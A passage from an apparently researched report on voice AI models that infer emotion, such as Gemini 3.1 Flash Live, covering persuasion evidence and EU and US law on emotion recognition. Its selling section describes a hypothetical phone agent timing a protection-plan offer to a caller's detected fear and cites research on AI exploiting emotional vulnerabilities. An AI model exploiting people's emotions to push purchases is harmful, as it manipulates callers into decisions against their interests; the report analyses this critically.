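Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live does not fill this gap. For severe risks, the card relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer. That model had not reached any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which Google DeepMind thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company reasoned that 3.1 Flash Live is less capable and so was unlikely to reach them either.

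The argument is sound for risks such as expert knowledge of weapons, where a weaker model knows less, and reasonable for persuasion that depends on facts. But typed tests don't measure some of a live voice model's abilities, such as using tone, timing its replies and picking up some of the listener's mood. People can also like a model for reasons unrelated to its general ability. In Artificial Analysis's arena, users preferred 3.1 Flash Live to every other system, though it completed far fewer tasks than the system that completed the most. A spoken version of the investment study, with 3.1 Flash Live as the adviser, would be a more direct test.

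### Selling to worried callers

The strongest argument that detecting emotion in speech helps manipulation is that people may unintentionally reveal fear in their voices that they could leave out of a typed message. Suppose a man calls an electronics company about a broken laptop that holds his only copy of his wedding photographs. An agent detects the strain in his voice and chooses that moment to offer a $12-a-month protection plan. He buys it, although he would have declined an hour later.

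Parts of this are plausible. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live recognised fear in staged calls, and an explicit rule from the developer got it to act on the fear in one of them. The engaging version of ChatGPT kept people talking longer, which would give a seller more chances. In a randomised experiment with 233 people, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that people's decisions about purchases and personal conflicts are susceptible to manipulation by AI that exploits biases and emotional vulnerabilities (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*).

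There is no evidence here that hearing a user's worry helps make a sale. None of the experiments described here compared a pitch timed to a detected feeling with the same pitch at an ordinary moment. The nearest research is on messages tailored to the recipient, and Akbulut and colleagues report that its findings conflict. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile, which is different from a passing feeling, were much more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

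The company could offer the plan to every caller, so it gains from detecting worry only if the offer works considerably better on worried people, or if offering it to everyone would drive customers away. An insurer could test this by having its agent make the offer at a random point in some calls and at the first sign of worry in others. The insurer would learn as much from cancellations as from sales, because customers who bought under stress might change their minds once they had calmed down.

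### Helping confused callers

The argument that hearing emotion mainly improves service requires much less of the technology. An agent that notices a doubtful "Right", as in the billing call, only has to ask one more question and doesn't have to overcome any resistance.

The persuasion experiments partly support this case. If AI changes minds mainly by making many claims quickly, then an agent that slows down, asks questions and waits for answers is less persuasive. In the ChatGPT trial, the engaging voice also failed to offer support less often than the neutral voice did (in 8% of its messages, compared with 13%).

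It has not yet been shown that an agent that responds to callers' tone helps them more than one that asks every caller whether the explanation was clear. Results from Litman and Forbes-Riley's physics tutor are not very encouraging, since students did not clearly benefit when it responded to their uncertainty.

Better emotion recognition would work equally well for reassuring worried callers and for selling to them, depending on the agent's instructions. A company could tell its agent, "If the caller sounds worried, explain what the warranty already covers", or "If the caller sounds worried, offer the protection plan". An inspector with only the transcripts would see the agent offering a plan at different points in different calls. To find out that worry had triggered the offer, the inspector would also need the recordings and the instructions.

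## Law on inferring emotion from a voice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI that infers emotion from the body or the voice. For example, a company whose phone agent offers a protection plan whenever a caller sounds worried must tell callers that software is inferring their emotions. The United States has no such federal statute, so callers there depend mostly on state laws about biometrics and recording.

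### Why a voice counts and a transcript does not

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data is personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include voice, gait and keystrokes among these characteristics. The definition therefore covers software that infers a mood from how someone types, but not software that infers it from the typed text.

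By the same logic, a cascaded system that guesses a caller's mood from the transcript most likely falls outside the definition, even though the words were originally spoken. Adding a speech emotion recogniser brings the system within it. A business could avoid most of these rules by analysing only transcripts, and it might lose little accuracy, since the models in both frustration studies relied mainly on the words.

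The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, counts data as biometric only if it can identify someone. The AI Act dropped that condition, so it applies whether or not the software can identify the caller. Häuselmann, Sears, Zard and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *EU law and emotion data* that the GDPR does not explicitly treat emotion data as a special category that needs extra protection. Regulators can still use the GDPR against emotion analysis. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded service calls.

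The European Union's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, an explanatory note in the AI Act, lists 11 emotions, including anger and satisfaction but not frustration or confusion. It excludes pain and fatigue as physical states. The Commission treats the list as examples, and its draft also counts frustration, curiosity and boredom as emotions. Confusion is less certain because it partly concerns what someone understands, but it would be odd to include curiosity and not confusion.

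Detecting a "readily apparent" expression, such as a raised voice or a whisper, is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Google's launch claims for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live cover both detection and inference. A model that only recognised pitch and pace would not meet the definition, but it probably would if it used them to infer that a caller was frustrated.

### Which rules apply now

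*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August. In the Act's terms, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers |
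| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Deployers |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers |

Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

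### One call with two voices

The workplace ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* justify the ban partly by the weak position of workers and students, and partly by doubts about the science. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban applies in physical and virtual workplaces, from recruitment to dismissal.

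A call centre that tracks its employees' anger through their voices breaks the ban. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that a call centre may track its customers' anger if it does not track its employees' emotions at the same time.

That condition becomes harder to meet when an employee joins the call. In the billing call, the customer is the only human speaking until the agent transfers her to an employee. If the company's software continues to analyse the call after that, it processes two people's voices. If the phone system records them on separate channels, the company can analyse only the customer's channel. If it mixes them into one recording, the software has to separate the speakers first, and it scores the employee whenever it confuses the two. A single score for the mood of the call would also reflect any irritation in the employee's voice. The safest choice is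 to stop the analysis at the transfer.

A company could also rate its employees by how customers sound when they hang up. This does not infer the employees' emotions, so the ban does not seem to apply, although someone's bonus could depend on it. (The Act separately treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk.)

The caller may also be an employee. Two of EVA-Bench's three areas were healthcare human resources and IT support, where staff often call their own employer's helpdesk. An agent that inferred frustration from a nurse's voice when she called her hospital about leave would probably break the ban, even if it could lawfully do the same with patients.

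The exceptions would rarely help. The Commission interprets "safety" as protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission does allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the employer keeps the data from those responsible for HR. A trainee could therefore practise on a simulated angry customer and get feedback on sounding calm, but the result must not reach a personnel file.

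### A tutor that hears confusion

Education is one of the uses Google suggests for its real-time models, and an obvious product is a voice tutor that slows down when a student sounds lost. Whether that is legal in the EU may depend on whether the student or a school chose the tutor. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives emotion detection in an online language course as an example of what the ban allows, and a school's use of it in admissions tests as an example of what it prohibits. The ban would thus not cover an adult who subscribes to the tutor at home, but a school that assigned the same tutor to its pupils would probably break it.

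A school might argue that the tutor detects uncertainty about an answer, as the Pittsburgh physics tutor did, and that uncertainty is not an emotion. This would be risky because the Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. The tutor could instead respond to wrong answers, repeated questions and remarks such as "I don't get it", without analysing the voice. Pupils might not lose much, since responding to uncertainty brought no clear benefit in the Pittsburgh experiment.

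### The ban on manipulation

A sales agent that exploits a caller's worry could fall under a different ban in the Act, which covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

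The agent may well have changed the decision of the man with the broken laptop, but the protection plan costs $144 a year, and it would be difficult to show that this is significant harm. The case would be much stronger against a lender that detected panic and steered the caller into a loan he could not repay. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A passing fear is not one of these, though severe debt could be.

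A regulator would also have to prove that the agent's technique distorted the decision, and the persuasion experiments offer little help with this.

### Notice now, heavier duties later

The duty to inform people is much easier to apply. The European Commission (2026) says in its final guidelines on transparency that the deployer must tell people about the emotion recognition no later than when they are first exposed to it. This rule does not require the deployer to explain its reasons, but data protection law may. The duty also covers recordings analysed later. A notice that a call "may be recorded for quality purposes" would not be enough, because it does not mention emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

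From December 2027, emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban will generally count as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, and build in human oversight. One example in the Commission's draft is a call-centre system that uses customers' tone, pitch and volume to decide when to pass an angry caller to a person. This is one of the most helpful ways an agent could use a caller's tone, but it is subject to the same requirements as software that scores customers for marketing.

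The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

Systems already on the market in December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A business that later replaced the model behind its agent could lose the exemption if regulators considered that a significant change.

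### Can a model infer an emotion without naming it?

This analysis assumes that the software infers emotion. That is clear when it outputs a label such as "angry", but less clear if a speech-to-speech model gives a gentler reply to a shaking voice without producing a label.

The best argument that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is not an emotion recognition system under the EU's AI Act is that Google built it for conversation. *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird written before the bans took effect, treats "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions as part of the first element of the definition. A model trained on human speech will pick up some sensitivity to tone, just as it picks up accents. If that were enough, nearly every voice assistant would be an emotion recognition system, and schools could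 hardly use any of them.

But the Act determines purpose partly from the provider's advertising, and Google advertised that the model adjusts to expressions of frustration and confusion. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also count high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes it. The Commission's description of inference also does not require the system to display a label, since a company could then avoid the law by removing the label and keeping the behaviour.

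The closest official statement is about AI companions. The Commission does not class them as high-risk in general, but says that some might be intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls and would then be high-risk. This leaves open whether a general assistant is high-risk.

The intended behaviour is probably a better test than the form of the output. A developer who writes "If the caller sounds frustrated, offer a person" has made inferring emotion part of the agent's purpose, whether or not the model ever names the feeling. Turning on affective dialog, in a model that supports it, also suggests that purpose. The developer of a recipe assistant with no such instruction has a much stronger argument that it falls outside the definition. Showing that the model often misses frustration would not help a developer, because the definition depends on what the system is for, and poor reliability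 is one of the Commission's reasons for regulating emotion recognition.

A developer who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk may take on a provider's duties, even though Google made the model.

### Biometric and recording laws in the United States

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, the best-known biometric law, requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 in damages. The law does not mention emotion, so it covers emotion detection only if measuring pitch and pace creates a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge let a claim proceed against a drive-through system that allegedly analysed customers' pitch, volume and other vocal features. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), which concerned faces, a federal appeals court held that the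 law covers only data capable of identifying someone. On that reading, a company that measured a caller's agitation but kept nothing that could identify her voice would have a good defence under the Illinois law, though not under the EU's definition.

A California law forbids using voiceprints or "voice stress patterns" to judge whether someone is telling the truth unless that person has consented in writing beforehand. An insurer that listened for lies in claims calls would need this consent, but a voice agent that listened for confusion probably would not.

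Recording laws apply more widely because they don't depend on what the software infers. US federal law generally requires the consent of one person on a call, while California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential calls. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies including Verizon sued Google, alleging that its contact-centre AI had listened to their calls without permission. Google argued that it had only supplied a tool. In February 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed, reasoning that Google could be an outside eavesdropper if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. The ruling was preliminary and concerned eavesdropping rather than emotion recognition. A company that analyses only transcripts may escape the EU's rules on emotion recognition but could still face a similar claim.

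### What Google requires of developers

Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as it stood in 2025, barred developers from using biometrics without legally required consent and from monitoring people without their consent. It did not mention emotion recognition by name. Whether a developer could infer frustration from a caller's voice under the policy therefore depended largely on local law, and developers must decide for themselves the questions that regulators have not settled.

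The Gemini API terms from the same year were stricter about children. They barred developers from using the API in services directed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. A voice tutor for schoolchildren built on that API would have broken the terms even if it did not analyze the pupils' tone.
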